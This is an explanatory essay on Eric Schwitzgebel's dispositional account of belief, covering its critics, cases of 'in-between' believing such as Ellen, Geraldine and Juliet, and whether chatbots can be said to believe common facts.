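# Belief as matching a dispositional stereotype, and how close a match is enough

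## Belief as a set of dispositions

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe something, and now also about whether chatbots believe things. On a theory that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has worked on for more than two decades, to believe something is to be ready to act, think and feel in the ways that go with believing it. ChatGPT and Claude almost always answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* credits language models with excellent stability on common knowledge of this kind. He finds it reasonable to say that ChatGPT "knows" the fact, but because of his theory, he says only that "perhaps" it "believes" it.

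The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses "belief" for roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, without the suggestion of faith or doubt that the word often carries in everyday talk. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk, and people hold nearly all of them without thinking about them. People believe propositions, which are what sentences express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in English and German. Belief is one of several attitudes a person can take to a proposition. For example, one traveller may hope that the train is late while another believes it. So the question about the chatbot is whether it believes the proposition about Paris or merely produces the sentence.

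### Triggers and manifestations

A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) gives dispositions a general form in which object O will enter state S, or is likely to, if condition C holds. He calls C's coming to hold the trigger and O's entering S the manifestation. Salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve (the manifestation) when put in water (the trigger). His other example is Carlos, who is disposed today to get angry if his car doesn't start. Carlos has that disposition even if the car starts and he stays cheerful all day.

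Beliefs seem to last in the same way. A woman who believes Lincoln was a great president still believes it in dreamless sleep, when she isn't thinking about him.

Conditionals like these have exceptions. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, describes an academic who is disposed to interpret colleagues' remarks charitably but fails to when asleep or in a foul mood. The academic still has the disposition, because it concerns what would happen across a range of normal conditions, which don't include sleep or a foul mood. Philosophers allow for such exceptions by adding "all else being equal", often in Latin as *ceteris paribus*.

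Schwitzgebel considers the objection that the "all else being equal" condition could let a defender dismiss any counterexample by saying that all else was not equal. He replies that most scientific generalizations carry the same condition. Rivers wear away the outer bank at a bend, but not when they are frozen, and this isn't considered a flaw in geology. His reply seems right, but it leaves open which conditions count as normal. People have had a lifetime to learn to judge this for one another, but only a few years to learn to judge it for chatbots.

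### Thin ice

Belief has many manifestations, unlike solubility, which has only one. The best-known illustration comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose 1949 work influenced most later dispositional accounts of the mind. Ryle considers somebody who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. Such a person readily tells others that it is thin, agrees when they say so, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. Besides saying and inferring these things, the person is also prone to skate warily, to shudder, to warn other skaters and to "dwell in imagination on possible disasters".

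That short list includes speech, action, inference and feeling. The range is a little surprising, because Ryle is known as a behaviorist, someone who takes talk about the mind to be talk about outward conduct. Schwitzgebel, in a 2000 draft of the same paper, points out that Ryle elsewhere allows for "silent colloquies" that nobody else could overhear. He claims Ryle, "a bit optimistically" in his own words, as the first, though wavering, advocate of a view that counts conscious experience as well as behavior. That reading is generous as an account of Ryle's work as a whole, but it fits the ice passage well.

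The mixture matters because accounts that stick to outward behavior face two standard objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Roderick Chisholm raised the first in 1957. Someone who believes it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and wants to stay dry. So nobody can analyze the belief about rain in terms of behavior without mentioning other beliefs and desires, which the behaviorist hoped to explain away. The second objection concerns people whose beliefs hardly affect their behavior. A Muscovite in 1937, for example, might believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and take great care never to let it show.

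Schwitzgebel avoids the first objection because he is not trying to translate talk of belief into some other vocabulary, so he can mention other beliefs and desires freely. The second objection is much weaker once private reactions count, since the Muscovite condemns the purges in silent speech and feels disapproval. But an account that includes conscious experience does little to help show that the mind is wholly physical, which many philosophers wanted an account of belief to do. It also means that if a chatbot feels nothing, it cannot match the part of the stereotype that involves feelings.

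### Representations

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions. Most philosophers of mind instead favor representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content playing the right causal role. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and forgets about it for several days, until a video about molluscs brings it to mind and Kai tells a daughter. Representationalism is attractive here because it is natural to think that something was stored when Kai read the fact, and was later retrieved and caused the remark. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, took the stored item to be a sentence in an inner language of thought. Philosophers often describe such sentences as being in a metaphorical "belief box".

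Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares representationalism and dispositionalism using the belief that there is beer in the fridge. On the representationalist view, a person who wants a beer retrieves a stored representation of where the beer is, does a little practical reasoning and walks to the kitchen. On the dispositionalist view, the person counts as believing because they are disposed to go to the fridge when thirsty, to say yes when asked, and to feel surprise at an empty shelf. Schwitzgebel writes of this second view, "Maybe there's a representation really stored in there; maybe not." The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about what goes on in someone's head and still disagree about which of those facts is the belief.

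Representationalists such as Eric Mandelbaum object that dispositions describe behavior without explaining it. A stored representation would explain why Kai spoke up, while "Kai was disposed to mention it" seems only to restate that Kai did. Schwitzgebel answers by comparing belief to extraversion. Something in the brain no doubt explains why extraverts behave as they do, but nobody would insist that being an extravert requires an internal switch set to "E". Psychologists can look for the causes of sociable behavior without defining "extravert" by a guess about those causes. Schwitzgebel's reply shows that researchers can likewise study mechanisms without using "belief" to name one of them. It does not show that stored representations are absent, and he doesn't claim that it does.

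Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also raises an objection of his own, which he calls the Problem of Tacit Belief. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, and perhaps that there are fewer than ten, or fewer than 127. If each belief is a stored item, there should be a definite number of them. A representationalist can say that the mind stores a few core beliefs and quickly derives the rest, but then a sharp line has to fall somewhere in what looks like a smooth series, and it is hard to see how to find it. Some representationalists suppose instead that the mind stores something like a map, which shows all these facts at once. But a map shows too much, including elaborate mathematical equivalents of "eight" that nobody believes until they have worked them out. A dispositionalist has no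 stored items to count, and can say that some ways of stating what the person believes about the planets are apt and others are strained or silly, with no sharp line between them.

### Superficial and deep accounts

The dispute reflects a more general distinction, which is the most important one when the candidate believer is a machine. Schwitzgebel calls an account of a property superficial if it identifies having the property with a pattern in some class of surface facts, and deep if it identifies having the property with whatever explains or produces that pattern. Suppose a heap of matter came together by chance into a molecule-for-molecule copy of a cat. The copy would be a cat on a superficial account that requires only looking and acting like one, but not on a deep account that requires descent from other cats.

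Which properties count as superficial depends on the subject matter. For belief, Schwitzgebel includes behavior, conscious experience, and mental steps such as drawing a conclusion, but not brain states or low-level architecture. Superficial properties need not be visible to others, so the surprise a person feels on finding the fridge empty counts even if nobody else observes it.

To test the two kinds of account, Schwitzgebel imagines cases that separate a subject's dispositions from its inner workings. In one, a 22nd-century brain scanner finds in Andi an inner sentence meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall. But if asked, Andi would say that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she is astonished when a zookeeper mentions six feet. In the other case, aliens from Beta Hydri happily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, daydream about going home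 loaded with it, and feel pleasure when a trade succeeds. Nobody knows what is inside them, and for the sake of argument it could be balsa wood. Schwitzgebel expects most people to say that Andi does not believe giraffes are born six feet tall and that the aliens do value molybdenum over gold.

The Andi case is weaker than it looks, because most representationalists can agree that she lacks the belief. They count a representation as a belief only if it plays the right role, and a sentence that never affects anything Andi says or expects plays hardly any role. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply. He suggests taking any deep account, finding the case where it allows the widest gap between inner structure and surface pattern, and asking which of the two we would rather have the word "believe" follow. He wagers, but does not establish, that we will usually choose the surface pattern. The alien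 case is stronger because it requires only an unfamiliar interior, but it is strictly about valuing, and it carries over to belief only if valuing and believing work alike.

Both cases rest on a simpler argument about why people care what others believe. Someone who wonders what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees wants to know whether they would make a suitable birthday present, and perhaps what the friend is privately thinking about a boyfriend who wears them. The friend's neural wiring matters only so far as it bears on these questions.

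If belief is superficial in this sense, whether the chatbot believes that Paris is the capital of France depends on the pattern of dispositions. A critic cannot rule out the belief by pointing out that there is only arithmetic inside, and a researcher cannot establish it just by finding an internal representation of that fact. This raises the question of whose dispositions they would be.

### What a language model is

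A language model is a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, turn one into a chatbot. They first train it to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and web forums. Then they adjust the numbers further, using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. When someone types a question, the model continues the dialogue by writing the Assistant's next turn.

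"The chatbot" can mean the trained model, a conversation, or the assistant character. The trained model is the set of numbers that training produces, and a great many people use it at once. A conversation is a single thread of text between one user and the model. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote the philosopher Jonathan Birch's observation that ten exchanges in a conversation might pass through ten copies of the model in ten data centers. The assistant character is the helpful party who appears to be talking. Marks and colleagues compare it to a character in a story that the model is writing, and an author can give a character opinions that the author does not hold. Philosophers dispute which of these, if any, has beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are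 talking to a virtual entity tied to the conversation thread, and he grants it only "quasi-beliefs".

### "Appropriate"

Whatever the right candidate is, it has some of the dispositions that go with believing that Paris is the capital of France. It states the fact when asked and uses it to answer other questions. Nobody has settled whether anything in it would feel surprise on reading that the government had moved to Lyon. A theory of belief has to deal with partial matches like this one.

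Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is "to match to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects the dispositional stereotype" for that belief, meaning the cluster of dispositions people are apt to associate with it. Nearly all the difficulty is in the word "appropriate". Schwitzgebel doesn't specify how much of the cluster a believer must have, or which parts. He thinks both vary with context and leaves them to the judgment of the ascriber, the person who is saying that someone believes something. So a student checking quiz answers and a philosopher wondering about machine minds could read the same chatbot replies about Paris and disagree over whether the chatbot believes them, without either being mistaken.

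## What it is to match a belief stereotype

Schwitzgebel illustrates stereotypes with the tiger, which people associate with stripes and four legs. An animal can lack either and still be a tiger, though not a stereotypical one. Stereotypes can also be inaccurate. If people generally pictured tigers in African jungles, living there would be part of the stereotype even though no wild tigers live there.

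His first example of a stereotype made up entirely of dispositions is a hot temper. People expect a hot-tempered person to flare up at small provocations, stay angry long after a fight and get frustrated quickly when thwarted. Being hot-tempered is just being disposed to react in these ways. The main claim of his 2002 paper is that belief works in much the same way.

### Beer in the fridge

The paper gives a fuller list of dispositions for Joe's belief that there is beer in the fridge. His behavioral dispositions are the easiest to list. He will say that there is beer in the fridge if the subject comes up, look there if he wants one, and readily offer one to a thirsty guest. He also has phenomenal dispositions, which are readinesses to have conscious experiences. He is apt to say silently to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and to feel surprised if he opens the door and finds none.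 His cognitive dispositions are readinesses to enter other mental states, for instance by concluding that there is beer in the house or by forming desires and habits that fit the belief. Some dispositions are mixed. If the beer seems to have run out, Joe may search the shelves anxiously, which involves both behavior and feeling.

Nobody could finish this list of dispositions, because every new situation adds another. Joe is presumably also disposed to leave beer off the shopping list and to doubt a housemate who says they are out of drinks. Since people cannot carry the whole list in their heads, Schwitzgebel defines the stereotype by what they are *apt* to associate with a belief, whether or not they have ever done so. Perhaps nobody has ever considered the belief that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, but anyone who hears of it can work out roughly how such a believer would act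 and think, for instance that they would expect a mess if the ball cracked. In a later paper Schwitzgebel uses the example of a nerdish love of squids, whose stereotype people can likewise work out when they first hear of it. People's ability to work out how a believer would act, think and feel therefore fixes the stereotype, and the best defense of the account relies on this ability.

No single disposition on Joe's list is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even the likeliest candidate for a sufficient one, a feeling of agreement when he says the sentence to himself, is not enough, because people can deceive themselves or sincerely agree with a sentence they don't understand, as a student might with a line of Kant. On this account, someone with all the dispositions always counts as a believer, and someone with none never does. Between these extremes, roughly, the more of the dispositions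 a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say that the person believes. Having a single disposition can also be a matter of degree.

### Central and marginal elements

A disposition is central to a stereotype if people widely agree that it belongs there, and marginal if they don't. People would list somewhat different features for a chair, but they agree on most of the central ones, so they largely agree about which chairs are typical. In *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, Owens (2014) applies the distinction to Joe's belief that there is beer in the fridge. Almost everyone would expect Joe to look in the fridge when he wants a beer. Fewer would expect him to offer one to a guest, because some people think hosts are selfish or usually serve tea. Failing to look in the fridge when he wants a beer is therefore strong evidence that Joe lacks the belief, and serving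 a guest tea is hardly any.

The central elements of the stereotype differ from one belief to another. For most beliefs, sincerely asserting what one believes is central, but Schwitzgebel describes an exception, a man who believes he is God's gift to women. He may never say this even to himself, and he may be an atheist. But he expects his advances to succeed, and when they fail he explains the failure away or quickly forgets it. Schwitzgebel thinks the case is on the border between an attitude and a personality trait. He argues that we should expect such borderline cases if attitudes and traits have the same structure, and that they are hard to classify if they don't.

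Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, answer that the man has an attitude, not a belief. They take a belief to be information, or sometimes misinformation, and say that what people do with it depends on their attitudes. The example does seem weak, because "God's gift to women" is mostly a joking way of calling a man vain. Loving children and wanting constant attention, also on Schwitzgebel's list of borderline cases, are not obviously beliefs either.

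Moore and Botterill also question the word "stereotype", which Hilary Putnam used in 1975 when writing about natural kinds such as tigers and gold. As Moore and Botterill explain, a stereotype in Putnam's sense helps people identify members of a kind but does not make anything a member. An animal is a tiger because of an underlying nature, perhaps still unknown, that normally produces the stripes, so an albino tiger is still a tiger. If belief were like this, matching the stereotype would only be a sign of belief, and the belief itself would be whatever inner state normally produced the match. Schwitzgebel would then have conceded the main point to the representationalists.

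He means something different, as Moore and Botterill acknowledge. No hidden nature could make a man hot-tempered if he had no tendency to get angry. So the tiger illustrates what a stereotype is, but only the hot temper shows what matching one is supposed to achieve. The real disagreement is over whether having a belief is more like being a tiger or more like having a hot temper, and no definition of "stereotype" can settle it.

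### Whose associations count

Schwitzgebel writes as if each belief had one stereotype, but admits that this is a simplification, since people do not all associate the same dispositions with a belief. One person could therefore be right to say that Joe believes something while another, with a different stereotype in mind, is right to deny it. Schwitzgebel accepts this in a footnote and calls the resulting relativism "ontologically superficial". The two speakers would be summarizing the same dispositions differently, and neither need be mistaken about what Joe would do or feel. He also suspects that people who share a cultural background seldom differ enough for this to matter.

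A decade later Schwitzgebel extended the account to attitudes in general, including hoping, fearing, trusting and loving. On this account, to have any attitude is primarily to match its stereotype, which typically comes from folk psychology, the everyday understanding people have of one another's minds. Schwitzgebel adds that some attitudes have further requirements. Nobody can know something that is false, for example, and perhaps nobody can have marital love for a spouse who has died. He adds this partly as a concession, and thinks that dispositions can often account for these requirements. For example, a widow arguably can't be disposed to make plans with her late husband, though she may be disposed to *try* to make them.

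According to the later paper, the judgment of "our well-educated English-speaking peers" fixes the stereotype by default. For new or specialized attitudes, the judgment of a smaller group is often more appropriate, such as the people who understood "narcissistic" when the word was first introduced. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, allows that scientists might construct the stereotype instead.

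He adopts the default only for the purposes of that paper, and gives no reason why education or the English language should matter in principle. Whose expectations we use makes little difference for the belief about beer, but it could make more for the belief that there is a ghost in the house. One community might expect a believer to leave out food, and another might expect them to call a priest. For the ghost belief, it seems better to use the expectations of people who know how such believers live, which is close to what he proposes for specialized attitudes.

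### Stingy Joe

Like other dispositions, those in a belief stereotype hold only if all else is equal. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in the fridge. He is disposed to agree when someone says so, but only if he hears the remark, understands the language, is physically able to show agreement and hasn't decided to lie. Schwitzgebel says that when one of these background conditions fails, Joe's deviation from the stereotype is excused and doesn't count against the belief at all. If Joe is stingy and won't offer his thirsty guest a beer or even admit that he has any, nobody would take this as a reason to doubt that he believes the beer is there. In Schwitzgebel's most extreme example, Joe keeps quiet because speaking would set off a hair-trigger bomb.

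Suppose the guest asks for a beer and Joe says there isn't any. There is no bomb, he isn't lying and he hasn't misunderstood the question. This deviation may well be unexcused, and we would naturally conclude that he doesn't realize the beer is there.

A missing private reaction is harder to excuse than missing behavior. Schwitzgebel finds it difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to imagine that Joe fully believes there is beer in the fridge but feels no surprise at finding none. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures with beliefs and desires about the weather who are built so that they can never act on them. Schwitzgebel counts this incapacity as an excuse for their complete lack of outward behavior, and classes them as believers because of their experiences and thoughts. If they lacked those too, he says, there would be no reason to regard them as believing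 anything.

What counts as an excuse also depends on what someone is trying to find out. If Joe can't form the words "there is beer in my fridge", that is an excuse when someone wants to know what he believes, but not when a doctor is testing his tongue.

To tell excused deviations from unexcused ones, Schwitzgebel considers whether a deviation is excused whenever it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances. The bomb stops Joe from speaking, but he may still be thinking about his beer, and once the danger has passed he will talk and act like any other believer. His sincere denial, by contrast, suggests that he will also fail to look in the fridge when he wants a beer, and will be surprised when someone else takes one out.

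Schwitzgebel doubts that this rule adds anything, because people who say that a generalization holds "all else being equal" already mean that some exceptions do not threaten its overall accuracy. He does draw from it two factors that people weigh when they judge an excuse. One is how widely the expected pattern would fail, given that this deviation has occurred. The other is how much it matters if the pattern fails in those circumstances, since they may be marginal or some other generalization may cover them. He thinks that a practiced, intuitive grasp of the subject guides people in weighing these factors better than any explicit rules would.

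He judges the rule he rejects a little too harshly. It gives no cutoff, but it does suggest a test: changing the circumstances to see whether the rest of the pattern comes back. Someone unsure about Joe could wait until the guest leaves and see whether Joe goes to the fridge. This helps with the first factor but not the second, because no observation of Joe can establish how much a given failure ought to matter.

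### Beliefs with hardly any stereotype

The account is harder to apply than the beer example suggests. Moore and Botterill argue that most beliefs have no dispositional stereotype to match. They start from the old objection about rain and umbrellas, that what a person does because of one belief depends on all their other beliefs and desires. They call this the argument from interactive function. For example, most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would not drink from it, but Socrates drank from his while fully believing that it held enough to kill him.

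Schwitzgebel would treat Socrates as an exception that can be explained. Moore and Botterill reply that this presupposes a standard response from which Socrates departs, and that beliefs by themselves have no standard responses. Joe's belief about beer seems to have one only because so many people like beer and offer it to guests. Someone horrified by alcohol might believe the same thing as Joe and throw the bottles out, or leave the house at once. They say the stereotype reflects common preferences and customs more than the content of the belief.

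Moore and Botterill sort beliefs into three classes by how regularly they connect with desires. In the first, which they call customary, norms or widespread desires make the response predictable. For example, people who think it is raining usually want to stay dry, so they take an umbrella, and a jogger who doesn't is an understandable exception. They say dispositionalists always take their examples from this class.

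In the second class, the belief affects what people do, but its effects vary enormously. Their example is the belief that it is 6.30 a.m. A person who wants more rest may stay in bed, while one who has a train to catch will get up at once. The believer might also be at an airport, on a motorway or on a battlefield. A full list of dispositions for this belief would be "horridly disjunctive", with one "or" after another, and people would have no typical 6.30 believer to picture.

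The third class contains beliefs with little regular connection to what most people want, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena. People understand this belief, but it is hard to say what it disposes anyone to do. The only disposition left seems to be a readiness to give the right answer, a view Moore and Botterill call the "quiz-game" version of dispositionalism. Even that readiness depends on a desire to be helpful, since a believer might reply "What's it to you?" Moore and Botterill also point out that a readiness to answer questions could not explain what animals believe.

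Beliefs can move from one class to another. Someone trained in geology may believe that the rocks in an old tin-mining area also contain lithium, and do nothing about it for years. If industry suddenly needs lithium for batteries, the same belief becomes relevant to many desires. Moore and Botterill take this as further evidence that the belief is the information and that the dispositions come from combining it with everything else in the person's mind.

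Owens, himself a dispositionalist, had raised a similar problem nine years earlier. If someone believes that Jill is single, how they behave when she comes to dinner depends on her age, their own age and whether they are married, among other things. Owens's lottery example is more troubling. Most people who learn the winning numbers conclude that they have lost again, feel slightly deflated and throw their tickets away. The winner, about one person in fourteen million, feels elated and phones friends. The winner departs from the usual pattern in almost every respect, yet obviously believes that those are the winning numbers.

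The lottery winner's elation is evidence that the winner has the belief. Schwitzgebel could excuse the winner for not feeling deflated, but an excuse can only cancel evidence against a belief, so it cannot explain why the elation counts in favor. Owens makes the same point about stingy Joe. When Joe lies about the beer and grows nervous as his guest approaches the fridge, his behavior makes sense only if he thinks there is beer inside. That behavior should count in favor of the belief, but a stereotype based on generous hosts does not include it.

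### Counterfactual and conditional dispositions

The best reply to the Napoleon example is that the quiz-game version leaves out most of the stereotype. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will conclude that he died on an island. That person would also be surprised by a plaque in Paris marking the house where he died, or by a film in which he died at Waterloo. These cognitive and phenomenal dispositions don't depend on wanting to be helpful. Most people will never see such a plaque, but a disposition concerns what would happen if they did. Schwitzgebel makes a related point about narrow attitudes, such as wanting a plum more than a peach. He says that most of the pattern "drifts" into the counterfactual, meaning what the person would do in situations that may never come up. He doesn't rule out that a marginal attitude might never show itself.

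The belief about the time needs a different reply, because it has too many manifestations, not too few. The dispositionalist can include the believer's desires in the triggers. Schwitzgebel did this from the start, since Joe looks in the fridge *if he wants a beer*. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 will hurry if they have a seven o'clock train to catch and will go back to sleep if they want to rest until eight. Someone who believes that it is 9.30 will do neither. The list of such conditionals is endless, as it was for beer, but people don't need to memorize it if they can work out the relevant part once they know the believer's plans, as they can for the custard-filled bowling ball.

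Schwitzgebel suggested conditional dispositions to Owens in 2011, together with the idea of "mini-stereotypes" for different types of believer. The belief that Jill is single might have one cluster of dispositions for people who would like to date her and another for people who would like to avoid her. Owens objects to both suggestions. If any desire can be part of a disposition's trigger, then any behavior can belong to the stereotype. Suppose there were a million-dollar prize for people who have beer in the fridge and can sing "My Way" while standing on their heads. Believing that there is beer in the fridge would then dispose someone who knew about the prize to try singing it that way. Stingy Joe would also match the stereotype perfectly by hiding his beer, so he would need no excuse. Mini-stereotypes would multiply until each person had their own, and Owens thinks the word "stereotype"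 would then no longer apply. He proposes matching a person's whole set of dispositions with a whole set of beliefs, desires and traits, with no separate stereotype for each.

His worry about excuses seems less serious than the rest. It makes little practical difference whether the stereotype includes "offers beer to guests", with stinginess as an excuse, or "offers beer to guests unless stingy", with no excuse needed. Schwitzgebel had already noted in a footnote that such choices need not affect judgments about what someone believes, though he prefers to keep the dispositions "simple and folksy". But the lottery winner's elation counts as evidence only if the stereotype includes at least some conditional dispositions, such as being disposed to feel elated if those are the numbers on one's own ticket.

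With that change, the account survives the objection that most beliefs have no stereotype. A pattern distinguishes people who think it is 6.30 from people who think it is 9.30, even though no single thing is typical of either group. Moore and Botterill could answer that the information explains the pattern and so must be distinct from it. They compare dispositionalism to defining the distance between two places by journey times on various kinds of transport. The comparison describes their objection fairly, but the objection is the general case for deep accounts over superficial ones, and it would apply just as much to the beer example. The examples of Napoleon and the early morning don't strengthen it.

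But the reply weakens the comparison with personality traits. People can often recognize a hot temper while knowing little else about a person, but to recognize the belief that it is 6.30, they usually need to know what else the person thinks and wants. Schwitzgebel can allow this, since he never promised to describe a belief without mentioning others. Still, this dependence on other attitudes makes the degree of match harder to understand. Nobody can work out what proportion of an endless list of conditionals a person satisfies, so the judgment has to rest mainly on which dispositions are central. People broadly agree in advance about which are central to the belief about beer, but they can hardly say which are central to a belief about the time until they know, for example, whether the believer has a train to catch.

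## People who match only in part

Some people have several of the central dispositions for a belief and lack several others. Schwitzgebel (2001), in *In-Between Believing*, says they are in an "in-between state of belief". They fit enough of the stereotype that it would be wrong to deny that they have the belief, but not enough for anyone simply to say that they have it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he compares such people to his computer, which hardly ever crashes except after a print job. If a friend asks whether the computer is stable, the most careful answer is to say when it crashes and when it doesn't. Similarly, the most careful way to describe Villia, an imaginary woman who is scrupulously honest about everything but her dating life, is to say what she is honest about and what she isn't.

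An account that bases belief on many dispositions can hardly avoid cases where a person matches the stereotype only in part. It could avoid them only by excusing every deviation, and then no deviation would count against a person's having the belief.

Someone can have mixed dispositions without being in between, though. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, imagines a skater who tells himself that the ice is thin, skates warily and shudders, but never warns anyone and doesn't object when others call the ice safe. He is probably a prankster who hopes to see somebody fall through. Rowbottom offers him as a counterexample because he plainly believes that the ice is thin, despite his mixed dispositions. But Schwitzgebel excuses the prankster's silence, as he excuses stingy Joe's. A person is in between only if some important deviations have no such excuse.

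Being in between believing something and not believing it is easy to confuse with a case where observers don't know what a person believes. The Muscovite who hid his disgust at Stalin's purges had a definite opinion. His neighbors had no idea what it was, but they could in principle have found out. In an in-between case, Schwitzgebel thinks we could know everything about the person and still be unable to say either that they believe the thing or that they don't.

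The other situation is middling confidence. Philosophers often measure confidence on a scale from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone with a confidence of 0.6 about an election result is a little unsure whenever the subject comes up. If Joe were only fairly confident about his beer, he would tell his guest "let me check" before offering any. By contrast, most of the people in Schwitzgebel's cases are sure of something on one occasion, and on another they are just as sure of the opposite, or act as if they were.

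### Ellen and Geraldine

Schwitzgebel's character Ellen studied Spanish for four years in high school. She learned from words such as *mesa* and *vaca* to treat Spanish nouns ending in "a" as feminine, and she readily agrees that all of them are. But she also correctly uses *anarquista*, which is masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would reject the rule if the word came to mind as a counterexample, but it usually doesn't.

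Ellen is disposed to state the rule, agree with it and feel confident about it, but not to follow it with every noun or stand by it when she thinks of an exception. Schwitzgebel calls this unreflective inconsistency, meaning that she has not connected the rule with the exceptions she knows. With enough reflection she would come to match the belief that *not* all such nouns are feminine. Until then, the best short description of her depends partly on why someone is asking.

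Geraldine's inconsistency is harder to resolve. Her teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticizes a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs, and she sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. She defends him with the same sincerity when her husband worries. Yet she feels afraid and suspicious when Adam slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, then take it back when her mood changed.

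Geraldine has many of the feelings and suspicions that go with believing that Adam smokes, but she is not consistently ready to admit that he does, even to herself, or to bear it in mind when she judges other parents. Schwitzgebel challenges the idea that her belief changes with the situation by asking what she believes while she is working hard on a client's account and not thinking about Adam. At that moment she is disposed both to defend him if her husband calls and to suspect him if he comes in looking bleary.

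Her case imperfectly fits what people ordinarily call self-deception. Philosophers have long argued over whether self-deceived people believe the unpleasant truth, the comfortable falsehood or both. Schwitzgebel says it is inaccurate to describe them as believing either one, and admits that few others have taken this view.

### Konstantin and Juliet

The third case involves forgetting. As a freshman, Schwitzgebel lived across the hall from a student called Konstantin and had a full, correct belief about his surname. He expects to have forgotten Konstantin entirely by the time he is eighty. Moore and Botterill describe the stages in between, using the general example of a friend's name. After twenty years, the person no longer recalls the name at once, but may recall it with a little effort and can still correct somebody's close guess. After another twenty, they may fail to notice that such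 a guess is wrong but still pick the name out of a list.

In the middle years, Schwitzgebel is still disposed to recognize the name but mostly not to recall it unprompted. He finds it odd to suppose that the belief disappears at some particular moment. His confidence doesn't decline smoothly either. Similarly, he could be completely unsure of an old telephone number until a prompt made him very confident.

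Rowbottom objects that even the freshman could not have recalled the surname while blind drunk. If failing to remember in some circumstances puts a person in between believing and not believing, he argues, then everyone is in between about everything. But Schwitzgebel can treat drunkenness as an excuse, as he does when Joe blacks out and fails to offer his guest a beer. The freshman will recall the name once he is sober, but a man of sixty who can't recall it at dinner while sober has no such excuse and may not recall it later either.

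Juliet, the fourth case, is a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and defends it sincerely and often. But on the first day of class, the black students never look bright to her. An excellent essay surprises her more if its author is black, and this bias affects her grading. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced of a black applicant's intelligence than of a white applicant's. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

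Juliet is disposed to assert the general claim, argue for it and feel sure of it, and to be shocked by blatant racism. The dispositions she lacks mostly concern particular people, such as a readiness to expect as much from a black student as from a white one. Schwitzgebel contrasts her with a man who trembles on a glass floor high in the air. The man still believes the floor will support him, because his deviation is narrow and arguably excused. Juliet's deviations appear in her teaching, hiring and casual conversation, and they include conscious judgments about how clever people are.

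### No further facts

Schwitzgebel holds that descriptions like these fully answer what the four people believe. Once all the relevant dispositions are clear, he writes, "the case is closed. There are no further facts to report." On his view, Geraldine has no inner record that would reveal whether she *really* believes that Adam smokes. He does think it worth asking why her dispositions diverge, but the answer would explain her condition without showing that she had believed or disbelieved it all along.

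This claim follows from his definition of belief, so it should not persuade anyone who rejects the definition. The better argument is that a plain yes or no sounds wrong for these people even after we have learned a lot about them. Moore and Botterill, who think the dispositional account is mistaken, agree that in such cases "there seems to be no clear answer".

Schwitzgebel admits that people still push for a clear answer. Everyday dealings depend on others matching our stereotypes, and we put some pressure on them to do so. If Ellen and Geraldine were typical, he says, belief stereotypes would have little purpose. Yet a decade later he suggests that being in between "might even be our usual condition". The two remarks are hard to reconcile if they are about all beliefs. They fit together better if people usually match the stereotypes for mundane beliefs well but not those for beliefs involving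 their values, which is close to what he says elsewhere. In his example of a mundane belief, a professor learns that John has replaced Georgia as head of the department and is immediately ready to put forms in John's mailbox and take questions to him. But coming to live as if one's students deserve respect takes much longer than sincerely concluding that they do.

### Degrees of belief

Rowbottom allows that people could be in between, but he argues that degrees of belief, the numbers from 0 to 1, can describe them well enough. His argument relies on the fact that a person's confidence in one thing depends on what else they take to be true. He writes D(p, B) for a person's degree of belief in a proposition p, given background information B. The same person can have D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B1) = 1 without contradiction, because the background differs. For example, someone working in an office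 may be confident that nobody is outside the door, then hear a knock and become just as confident that somebody is there.

Rowbottom says that his criticism applies equally to the examples in Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper, which include Ellen. Let p be the rule that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Let B be what Ellen has in mind when someone asks her about the rule, and let B1 be the same with *anarquista* added. Her degree of belief in p is close to 1 given B and close to 0 given B1. This accounts for both of her confident answers without assigning her a degree of belief of 0.6. So Schwitzgebel can't answer Rowbottom just by pointing out that Ellen lacks middling confidence, because Rowbottom's criticism doesn't require her to have it.

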